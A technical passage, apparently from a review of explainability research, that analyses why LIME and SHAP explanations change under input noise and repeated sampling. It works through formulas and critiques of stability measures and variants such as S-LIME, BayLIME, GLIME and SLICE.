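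Noise can have a larger effect when the model depends on combinations of pixels. With Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, noise that moves a region boundary into the shape would halve the weight of the region that had contained the whole shape, even though the detector still outputs 1.

Redrawn regions can't be the whole explanation for the results on digits, because occlusion doesn't use superpixels and its explanations also changed dramatically.

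Explanations of tabular data have the same problem at the boundaries between ranges. Jobson (2022), in *Want robust explanations?*, notes that explanations can be unstable there even when nearby predictions are stable. In the earlier model that adds 0.01 per year of age, with four age ranges, LIME's weight for age is −0.07 at 39.9 and 0.07 at 40.1. The ratio of the change in weight to the change in age is about 0.7 per year. For ages 39.99 and 40.01 it is about 7, and it keeps growing as the ages get closer, even though the model is a straight line.

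Features that a network learns can move as well. The companion paper proposes a self-explaining neural network, which computes its output as

$$f(x)=\theta_1(x)h_1(x)+\dots+\theta_k(x)h_k(x),$$

where each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly a learned concept is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight. Like a CEN, the network predicts through its own explanation. A penalty in training keeps the weights from changing much unless the concepts change. On MNIST, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only from 99.11% to 98.7%.

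For this network, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, not by the change in the image. The ratio can therefore stay low even when faint noise changes the concepts a lot. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports small changes to the input that left the output the same but produced very different concepts, both in this network and in another that explains its predictions by comparison with learned prototypes.

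### Making the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to divide the original image into regions and use the same boundaries for the noisy copy, so that each weight refers to the same pixels in both. In the six-pixel example, both regions would keep their weights of 0.3. For tables, the same remedy would keep the range around the original value, such as ages 38 to 48, even if the noisy value falls just outside it.

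When the regions have already changed, the explanations can instead be compared as pixel maps, although this doesn't remove the effect of the new boundary. Dividing each region's weight equally among its pixels, rather than copying the full weight to every pixel, keeps the total the same. In the example, each of the first four pixels then goes from 0.10 to 0.15, and each of the last two goes from 0.10 to 0.

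Four explanations can separate the effects.

| Image | Regions from | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original image | – |
| Noisy | Original image | Effect of the input |
| Original | Noisy image | Effect of the features |
| Noisy | Noisy image | Both effects together |

The third row best isolates the effect of the features, because the model, image and prediction are the same as in the first row. As in the earlier comparisons, each row needs several runs.

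If the regions are kept fixed, one can also reuse the same on/off patterns for the original and noisy images. Any difference between the explanations then comes from the model's outputs on the two sets of perturbed images. Least-squares weights are weighted sums of these outputs, so if LIME keeps all the features, the change in the weights equals the weights of a surrogate fitted to the change in the outputs.

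### The model may be what changed

The main objection to stability tests is that if a model responds unevenly to small changes in its input, a faithful explanation should change too. For example, the function $x+0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from the straight line $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope is 2 at $x=0$ and about 0 at $x=0.00314$. A method that reports the exact slope will correctly give very different answers for these two inputs.

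Noise can change a LIME explanation even when it barely changes the prediction, because LIME also uses the model's outputs on altered inputs. Suppose noise lowers a digit's log-odds by 0.5, no matter how much of the digit is hidden. If the log-odds of the full digit are 10, its probability falls by only 0.00003. With half the digit hidden, the log-odds may be 0.5, and the same noise lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.50. Testing the model's sensitivity to noise therefore requires measuring how its outputs change on the altered inputs as well as on the original.

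*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows how a smooth model limits the change in its explanations. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance that its input moves. The paper proves that this limit still holds when some features are hidden, if the replacement values don't depend on the visible features. A Shapley value averages differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most $2L$ times the distance. The analysis also covers LIME's weighted regression, and the experiments confirm that making a model smoother can make its explanations more stable.

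These guarantees assume fixed features, so they don't cover redrawn superpixels. They also don't cover decision trees, whose outputs jump at every split, so no finite $L$ exists. These jumps may have contributed to the high ratios for the random forest on the Boston data.

Jobson tested the objection on the same data by smoothing a random forest, averaging its predictions over 100 noisy copies of each input. LIME's score, an average of the largest ratio for each record, fell by only 6%, from 2.78 to 2.60, though Jobson calls this a substantial improvement. Either the smoothing was too weak or most of the instability had other sources, such as the ranges, the random draw or the selection of only three features per explanation. With smoothing, LIME also explains a slightly different model from the one in use.

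Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the objection themselves and reply that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand what the model has learned about the world needs the influences that stay the same across similar inputs. They argue that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model.

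### Straight lines with tiny ripples

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) extend the argument about jagged models by asking what a user can learn about a model from an explanation beyond what the prediction already shows.

The definition of an informative explanation starts from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the user considers possible. After seeing the prediction at $x_0$, the user can rule out every function with a different output there, which leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. After seeing the explanation, the user can also rule out every function that would have received a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for $n$ other inputs drawn at random, there is a positive probability that some combination of outputs on those inputs is possible under $\mathcal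 F_{\text{predict}}$ but impossible under $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole function. But Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is completely uninformative if the user knows only that the model stays within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

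The proof starts with any function $g$ that fits the prediction and any finite sample of other inputs. With probability 1, none of these inputs is exactly $x_0$, so some small region around $x_0$ contains none of them. Adding a tiny ripple to $g$ inside this region can give it any gradient at $x_0$. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 can change the slope by 100 if it is narrow enough. With the right ripple, $g$ has the same gradient at $x_0$ as the real model and its outputs on the sample are unchanged, so the gradient doesn't rule out any combination of those outputs.

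The gradient becomes informative again if it can't change too quickly from one input to the next, though a limit on its size isn't enough. It is also informative if we know it is stable around $x_0$, so stability tests can help show whether a gradient is informative, as well as compare methods.

Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient, but the proof doesn't apply to LIME with widely spread perturbations, because the fitted line then averages over the ripples. If a ripple is at most $\varepsilon$ high and the perturbed values have a standard deviation of $s$, it can change the slope of the line by at most $\varepsilon/s$. For a ripple of 0.001 and a spread of 0.1, the slope changes by at most 0.01. A very narrow kernel would make LIME sensitive to the ripples again.

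The theorem has limited implications for real models because it covers every function that a class allows, and training may rarely produce such ripples. But a user who relies on the ripples being rare has to show this for the model in question.

### Perfect stability without information

A program that returned "income matters most" for every applicant and every model would have a Lipschitz estimate of zero, the best possible score, because its explanation never changes. In Günther and colleagues' terms, this explanation is trivial, because every function in the class would receive it, so it rules out none of them.

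The usual reply is to measure stability together with faithfulness. In their companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this by removing features one at a time and correlating the drop in probability with the weights. An explanation that gives the same weights for every input would generally fail that test. But constant weights are correct for a linear model, so a low Lipschitz estimate alone is not evidence of a fault either.

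### A stability index for business data

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, introduced a more recent measure in March 2026, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They make 20 noisy copies of a record, explain each one and compute

$$\text{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average of }\sum_j w_j\,|e_j(x)-e_j(x')|}{\sum_j w_j\,|e_j(x)|}\right),$$

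where $e_j$ is the explanation's weight for feature $j$ and $w_j$ is proportional to one divided by the feature's original rank. With 20 features, the top five account for 63.5% of the total importance in the index. A score of 1 means that no weight changed. A score of 0.829 means that the average change was about 17% of the size of the original explanation, so CIES, unlike the Lipschitz estimate, doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

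Văduva and colleagues applied the index to four kinds of tree-based model on three datasets: customers leaving a telephone company (Telco), credit risk in Germany, and employees leaving their jobs. The table shows the average scores for models trained on the original, unbalanced data.

| Model | Telco: LIME | Telco: SHAP | Credit: LIME | Credit: SHAP | Employees: LIME | Employees: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
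| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.954 | 0.791 | 0.973 | 0.745 | 0.936 |
| XGBoost | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.654 | 0.894 | 0.669 | 0.808 |
| LightGBM | 0.810 | 0.879 | 0.636 | 0.930 | 0.524 | 0.936 |
| CatBoost | 0.800 | 0.903 | 0.713 | 0.969 | 0.652 | 0.961 |

The noise affects only numerical columns. Its standard deviation is 3% of the value, or 0.03 if the value is zero. Categorical features, such as the type of contract, never change, so 13 of the 20 features in the credit data stay the same.

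The published algorithm adds the noise after scaling the columns. If the scaling subtracts each column's average, as common methods do, the 3% applies to the distance from the average. Suppose monthly charges average $65. The noise for a customer who pays $68 would then have a standard deviation of 9 cents, compared with about $2 if it were 3% of the bill. Such noise would change a typical customer's data much less than the rounding errors and reporting delays that Văduva and colleagues want to imitate.

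LIME scores lower than SHAP in every case, but the comparison isn't fair. The SHAP values were exact, whereas LIME samples random perturbations, and Văduva and colleagues don't mention using the same sample each time. They also don't report LIME's score with no noise added to the input, which would show how much of the gap comes from this random sampling.

The SHAP scores are better evidence about the models, because they contain no sampling noise. Văduva and colleagues also trained each model on data balanced with SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of the rarer class. With this balancing, LightGBM's SHAP score on the employee data fell from 0.936 to 0.700. The explanation method and the features were the same, so the new model must have caused the drop.

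The way explanations change with noise also suggests that the models contribute to the instability. In a test on balanced Telco data, ten times as much noise lowered LightGBM's stability score from 0.882 to 0.761, so the average change in the explanation only about doubled. If the explanations changed smoothly, it would have grown about tenfold. The output of tree models changes in steps, and even very small noise can move a value across a split.

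Văduva and colleagues tried to separate the model's sensitivity from the explanation's by correlating CIES with prediction stability. The rank correlation was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other models. They conclude that at least 80% of the variation in CIES for those other models is independent of prediction stability. But they measured predictions only for the noisy records, not for the mixed records that SHAP uses to calculate its weights. The noise may also have changed the model's predictions for those mixed records, so the remaining variation isn't necessarily due to the explanation method.

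## Repeated runs with the same features

Two LIME runs on the same prediction, with the same model and features, differ only because of sampling noise. Patel measured this noise for the income data by rerunning each method with a new seed. A short calculation shows how large the noise is and what it depends on.

### How much a weight varies between runs

Suppose each feature is on in half of the perturbations, independently of the others, as in LIME for images. If all perturbations count equally, a feature's weight approaches the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. This follows from Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for wide kernels.

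With $n$ perturbations, each average covers about $n/2$ outputs. The regression accounts for the variation that comes from the other features, which leaves the residuals, the gaps between the model's outputs and the surrogate's. If the residuals have a standard deviation of $s$, each average has a variance of $s^2/(n/2)$. The variances of the two averages add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_j)\approx\frac{s^2}{n/2}+\frac{s^2}{n/2}=\frac{4s^2}{n}.$$

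The standard error, the typical distance between one run's weight and its long-run value, is therefore $2s/\sqrt n$. If $s$ is 0.2 and LIME uses its default of 1,000 perturbed images, the standard error is 0.013. Reducing it to 0.001 requires 160,000 perturbed images, because halving the error requires four times as many images.

A model normally returns the same output whenever it receives the same perturbation, so the residuals, and therefore $s$, reflect only what a weighted sum of the features can't express. For "Must see. Funny.", the surrogate with three separate words is off by 0.15 on every pattern. With 1,000 random perturbations, each weight has a standard error of 0.0095. If "must see" is a single feature, the surrogate fits exactly and $s$ is zero, so a few perturbations give the same weights in every run. Choosing better features can therefore improve repeatability more than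 adding perturbations.

Closeness weights increase the variance because some perturbations count less than others. The increase is small with LIME's default settings for images. With a hundred patches, 1,000 weighted perturbations give about the same variance as 970 equally weighted ones. With a very narrow kernel, they may give the same variance as only a few. For text, the formula is a rough guide at best, because LIME's way of deleting words makes the features correlated.

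### Why rankings get worse with more features

Adding features usually shrinks each true weight but not its error. Suppose hiding a whole photograph lowers the output by 0.8, and the weights of the regions add up to 0.8. The table assumes 1,000 perturbations and an $s$ of 0.2.

| Regions | Average weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

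The average weight is about four times its standard error with 16 regions, but smaller than its standard error with 100. The standard error grows slightly at 400 regions because $n$ in the formula should be reduced by about the number of features, which matters only when there are many features.

Rankings depend on the gaps between weights, and these gaps shrink too. If two regions have true weights of 0.05 and 0.04, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.018, so the weaker region ranks higher in about 29% of runs. With 10,000 perturbations, this happens in about 4% of runs. If the true weights are equal, as for "must" and "see", either one is equally likely to rank higher, however many perturbations LIME uses.

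This pattern fits the scanned documents, where Telnoff and colleagues found lower rank correlations between runs when they divided the page more finely.

### Evidence from repeated runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently across runs.

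They also compared 20 runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 1 for the top two together. Every run therefore had the same top two features, and the average of 0.61 means that one of them ranked first in 15 runs and the other in five. A user who ran LIME once would have had a one in four chance of seeing the less common order.

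The results were much worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. Its input was 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features. The average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features have an index of 0.25.

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six groups. Three features determined the labels in each group, but not always the same three. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the groups instead of those that determined the labels within them.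 For one point, LIME selected the right features when it drew its perturbations from a range a tenth as wide.

More perturbations wouldn't have corrected this error, because it came from where LIME sampled. The test isn't conclusive about LIME, though, because the "right" features are the ones that determined the labels, and the random forest may have learned something slightly different.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the random sample, the choice of settings such as the width of the perturbations, and how credible the explanation makes the model look, which varies between inputs. Only the first is sampling noise. They illustrate the third with a classifier that separates posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, but for another, most of the words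 it selected were unrelated to either topic.

On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, for both people whose predictions the researchers examined. The researchers consider these explanations trustworthy, partly because the explanations varied so little. This agreement rules out large sampling noise but doesn't show that the surrogate described the model well. The model was also a random forest trained to imitate the COMPAS scores, because the researchers had no access to the original model.

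### Two stability indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures that run from 0 to 100. One, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), is the percentage of selected features that two runs share, averaged over pairs of runs. If each run selects seven features and two runs share six, that pair scores 86. Runs that picked seven of 20 features at random would score 35 on average.

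The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For each run, Visani and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval around each selected feature's weight. Their variance formula includes the closeness weights and the penalty on large weights, and reduces to $4s^2/n$ in the simple case above. CSI is the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

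Overlap is a lenient criterion. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the weights differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens by chance in about 0.6% of pairs. That percentage is the same with 50 perturbations as with 50,000, because fewer perturbations make the intervals wider. A CSI of 99 therefore means that the weights vary about as much as the formula predicts, but they may still vary a lot.

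CSI falls when the formula underestimates the variation. A very narrow kernel can cause this, because only a few perturbations then have any influence, while the formula still counts all of them. A low CSI is therefore a useful warning about the settings, but the error can be large or small when CSI is high. The standard error would be more informative, and LIME could report it after a single run.

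Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit risk model trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. The model used 20 features, and each explanation showed seven. Over ten runs, one choice of settings scored high on both indices, while a poor choice of kernel width and penalty gave a different explanation each time. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The researchers acknowledge that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly.

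A related method, *OptiLIME* (2020), uses these indices to choose LIME's settings. It picks the most stable settings that still give an adequate R-squared. Zhou and colleagues object that choosing a different kernel width doesn't make LIME more stable at any given width. The kernel width also affects what the weights measure, as the worked example showed.

### S-LIME: sampling until the order is clear

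The best-known methods for stabilizing LIME date from 2020 to 2024. S-LIME, from 2021, chooses the number of perturbations automatically.

When LIME selects features with Lasso, it adds them one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet reproduce. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would beat the runner-up again in a new sample. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are their estimated correlations and $v/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference, S-LIME accepts the leader when

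$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the threshold for the chosen confidence level, for example 1.645 for 95%. The variance is doubled because both the current sample and the new one are random. If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the number of perturbations to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2,\qquad z=\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{\sqrt{2v/n}},$$

and starts again. With 1,000 perturbations and a $z$ of 0.8, it would need about 4,200. Since two equally important features would keep it sampling forever, users set a maximum.

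The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 runs.

| Features compared | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 1: LIME | Sepsis, patient 1: S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 2: LIME | Sepsis, patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
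| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

These are large improvements, but S-LIME also used far more perturbations. LIME used 1,000 in every case, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the sepsis patients. With a hundred times as many perturbations, plain LIME would have a tenth of the sampling noise. The test's main advantage is that it stops early when the order is already clear.

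Another experiment shows that repeatability and correctness are separate matters. Zhou and colleagues explained a known function,

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5,$$

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). S-LIME scored a perfect 1 at every position. The researchers expected $x_1$ to come before $x_2$, but the slopes at this point are 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so the expected order seems to be the wrong way round. A Jaccard index can't detect such an error, because it compares the runs only with each other.

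### BayLIME: combining the sample with a prior

Each extra perturbation requires another query to the model. *BayLIME* begins with a case where queries are slow. With a limit of 20 seconds per explanation, the researchers' computer could process only about 100 perturbations of a photograph, and three runs gave noticeably different results.

BayLIME reduces the noise by combining the sample with a prior, an estimate of the weights made beforehand. For a single standardized feature and equal closeness weights, the result is

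$$w=\frac{k}{k+n}\,w_{\text{prior}}+\frac{n}{k+n}\,w_{\text{sample}},$$

where $k$ sets how many perturbations the prior counts for. The prior is the same in every run, so a larger $k$ makes the runs more alike.

However, the prior can bias the weights. Suppose the correct weight is 0.30 and the prior is 0.10, with both $k$ and $n$ at 200. The weights from repeated runs would vary half as much as LIME's, but they would center on 0.20 instead of 0.30. Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

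Across 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, LIME's runs agreed poorly when they used fewer than about 200 perturbations. BayLIME increased agreement by using informative priors taken from explanations of similar houses. Without an informative prior, it was indistinguishable from LIME. In some settings with a prior, agreement first fell as the number of perturbations grew, because the constant prior lost influence before the sample became reliable. Agreement between runs can therefore fall while the explanation is improving.

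A good prior can also improve accuracy. One test used networks with a backdoor, a small pattern that makes a network misclassify any image containing it. The pattern's location is known, so the explanation can be checked against it. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, a program that searches for backdoors. The table shows the average overlap between the highlighted area and the pattern over 500 images, where 1 is a perfect match.

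| Method | BadNet network | TrojanAttack network |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The gains are small. For BadNet, the prior helped although it missed the pattern completely, apparently because it pointed to a place close by.

### GLIME: drawing perturbations where they count

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) argues that LIME's closeness weights cause much of its sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to protect LIME from that noise.

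In their version of the kernel, the closeness weight of an image with $h$ hidden superpixels is $\exp(-h/\sigma^2)$. With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, hiding one superpixel reduces it to about one ten-millionth. LIME hides about half of the superpixels in most images, and if there are 20 superpixels, an image with half of them hidden has a closeness weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one image in 50,000 has at most one hidden. The closeness weights in the sample then add up to so little that the penalty on large weights in the linear model dominates, pushing all the model's weights towards zero and leaving their order largely to chance.

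Tan and colleagues propose including the closeness weight in the sampling. Their GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial seemed stable with 200 to 400. Removing LIME's closeness weights also made LIME more stable at this $\sigma$, which supports their account of the instability.

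However, the account doesn't apply to LIME's default settings for images. Tan and colleagues measured closeness by Euclidean distance, whereas the default code that Garreau and Mardaoui describe uses cosine distance. Under cosine distance, an image with half its superpixels hidden still has a weight of about 0.50.

GLIME-Binomial's best results may also mean little. At a $\sigma$ of 0.25, its formula gives each superpixel about a one-in-nine-million chance of being hidden. With 100 superpixels and 1,024 samples, about 99% of runs would contain only copies of the original image, which provide no information about the superpixels. If all the weights are tied, sorting them can return the same top 20 every time. The table compares results at 1,024 samples for GLIME-Binomial and ALIME, an earlier variant that uses a neural network to measure closeness.

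| σ | Superpixels hidden by GLIME-Binomial | Jaccard: GLIME-Binomial | Jaccard: ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.998 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.661 | 0.640 |

GLIME-Binomial's agreement across runs falls steeply once it hides superpixels at a noticeable rate, and at $\sigma = 5$ its lead over ALIME nearly disappears. This suggests that much of its near-perfect score came from leaving the image unchanged.

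The theoretical claim that GLIME-Binomial converges "exponentially faster" than LIME also needs care, because it compares the numbers of samples that Tan and colleagues prove are enough for each method. That number is exponentially larger for LIME, but LIME may need far fewer samples than that, so the comparison doesn't prove that it needs more than GLIME-Binomial.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. Its Jaccard index is about 0.91 at 1,024 samples for every $\sigma$ in the table. But its weights describe the response to small changes in the image rather than to missing regions, so using it also changes what the explanation measures.

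### SLICE: removing regions whose sign is uncertain

A region may count for a prediction in one run and against it in the next. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) introduced SLICE, which removes such regions from the explanation.

SLICE first resamples the existing perturbations with replacement and refits the surrogate 10,000 times. If a superpixel's weight is positive in some refits and negative in others, SLICE removes it from the features. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. SLICE also replaces LIME's plain fill with a blurred copy of the region, using the amount of blur that gives the highest R-squared, adjusted for the number of features.

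The removal rule is strict. If the refits vary as much as the formula predicts, a superpixel needs a weight of nearly four standard errors to keep the same sign in all 10,000 refits. With 1,000 perturbations and an $s$ of 0.2, that weight is about 0.047, so the rule would remove a region with a real but modest influence. Keeping the removed regions visible can also change the other weights, just as the weight of "must" changed when "see" was always present.

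Bora and colleagues ran each method 20 times on 100 photographs with two networks. They measured consistency by multiplying two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first is high when the signs rarely change. The second compares the rankings, and about 80% of its value depends on the top region alone. The supplement to *SLICE* (2024) gives the median differences for each combination of network and dataset.

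| Comparison | Median gain of full SLICE |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| BayLIME | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| SLICE with blur but no removal | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| SLICE with removal but no blur | 0.51 to 0.56 |

Blur alone achieves most of the gain, so the improvement comes mainly from the new fill, which changes what it means for a feature to be "off", and much less from detecting uncertain signs. The comparison with LIME also used a black fill instead of LIME's default mean colour, although mean colour gave high agreement between runs in the inpainting experiments.

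*Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’* repeated the tests on the original two datasets and a third, and confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME.

### Newer methods and comparisons

Several recent methods choose the perturbations more carefully. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) points out that random perturbations may cover too little of the range of the model's outputs for a linear fit to work. It uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible perturbations into groups and samples from each, with corrections that keep the estimates unbiased. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a limited number of measurements.

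Other methods avoid random perturbations. DLIME, an older method that still serves as a baseline, fits its surrogate to real training records from the cluster nearest to the input. This makes it deterministic, but Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few records.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares a new LIME variant with five others, including GLIME, DLIME and BayLIME. It runs BayLIME without an informative prior "to ensure a fair and general comparison". BayLIME is indistinguishable from LIME in that setting, so the comparison can't measure what a good prior would add.

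SHAP has the same problem when it relies on sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that rerunning it on the same model and input can change the top-ranked features, including the first. The distance between two lists of weights can understate this, because a tiny change can swap two features with weights of 0.101 and 0.100. A better sampling method didn't eliminate the changes in rank.

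This noise can matter more or less than other sources of disagreement, depending on the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 between KernelSHAP runs on one model and 0.145 between different models. TreeSHAP, an exact method for tree-based models, had zero variance between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that differences between models generally caused more disagreement than the explanation method on small datasets, and less on large ones.

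*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses repeated runs to measure how clearly the weights of different features can be told apart. This measure suits rankings better than CSI does, because the order of two features is uncertain when their weights overlap. The results for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although five runs made the features of one dataset look more distinct than they were.

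### Repeatable answers to a badly chosen question

The easiest way to get identical explanations is to fix the random seed, so that LIME draws the same perturbations each time. The Jaccard index is then 1 and both of Visani and colleagues' indices are 100, but the explanation is no more accurate. If a region's correct weight is 0.050 and the chosen seed gives 0.037, every rerun will give 0.037. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a result, but estimating the error from reruns requires different seeds. Averaging ten runs with different seeds is about as accurate as a single run with ten times as many perturbations.

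Using more perturbations brings the weights closer to their long-run values, but those values depend on the features. In the worked example, which had no sampling noise, "see funny" always came first when it and "must" were the features, even though the classifier responds to "must see". With enough perturbations, S-LIME would find this order clear, and SLICE would keep both features because their weights are clearly positive. The surrogate's R-squared of 0.74 is a hint that these features miss something, which agreement between runs does not reveal. Only trying "must see" as a feature would show that another grouping fits the classifier exactly.
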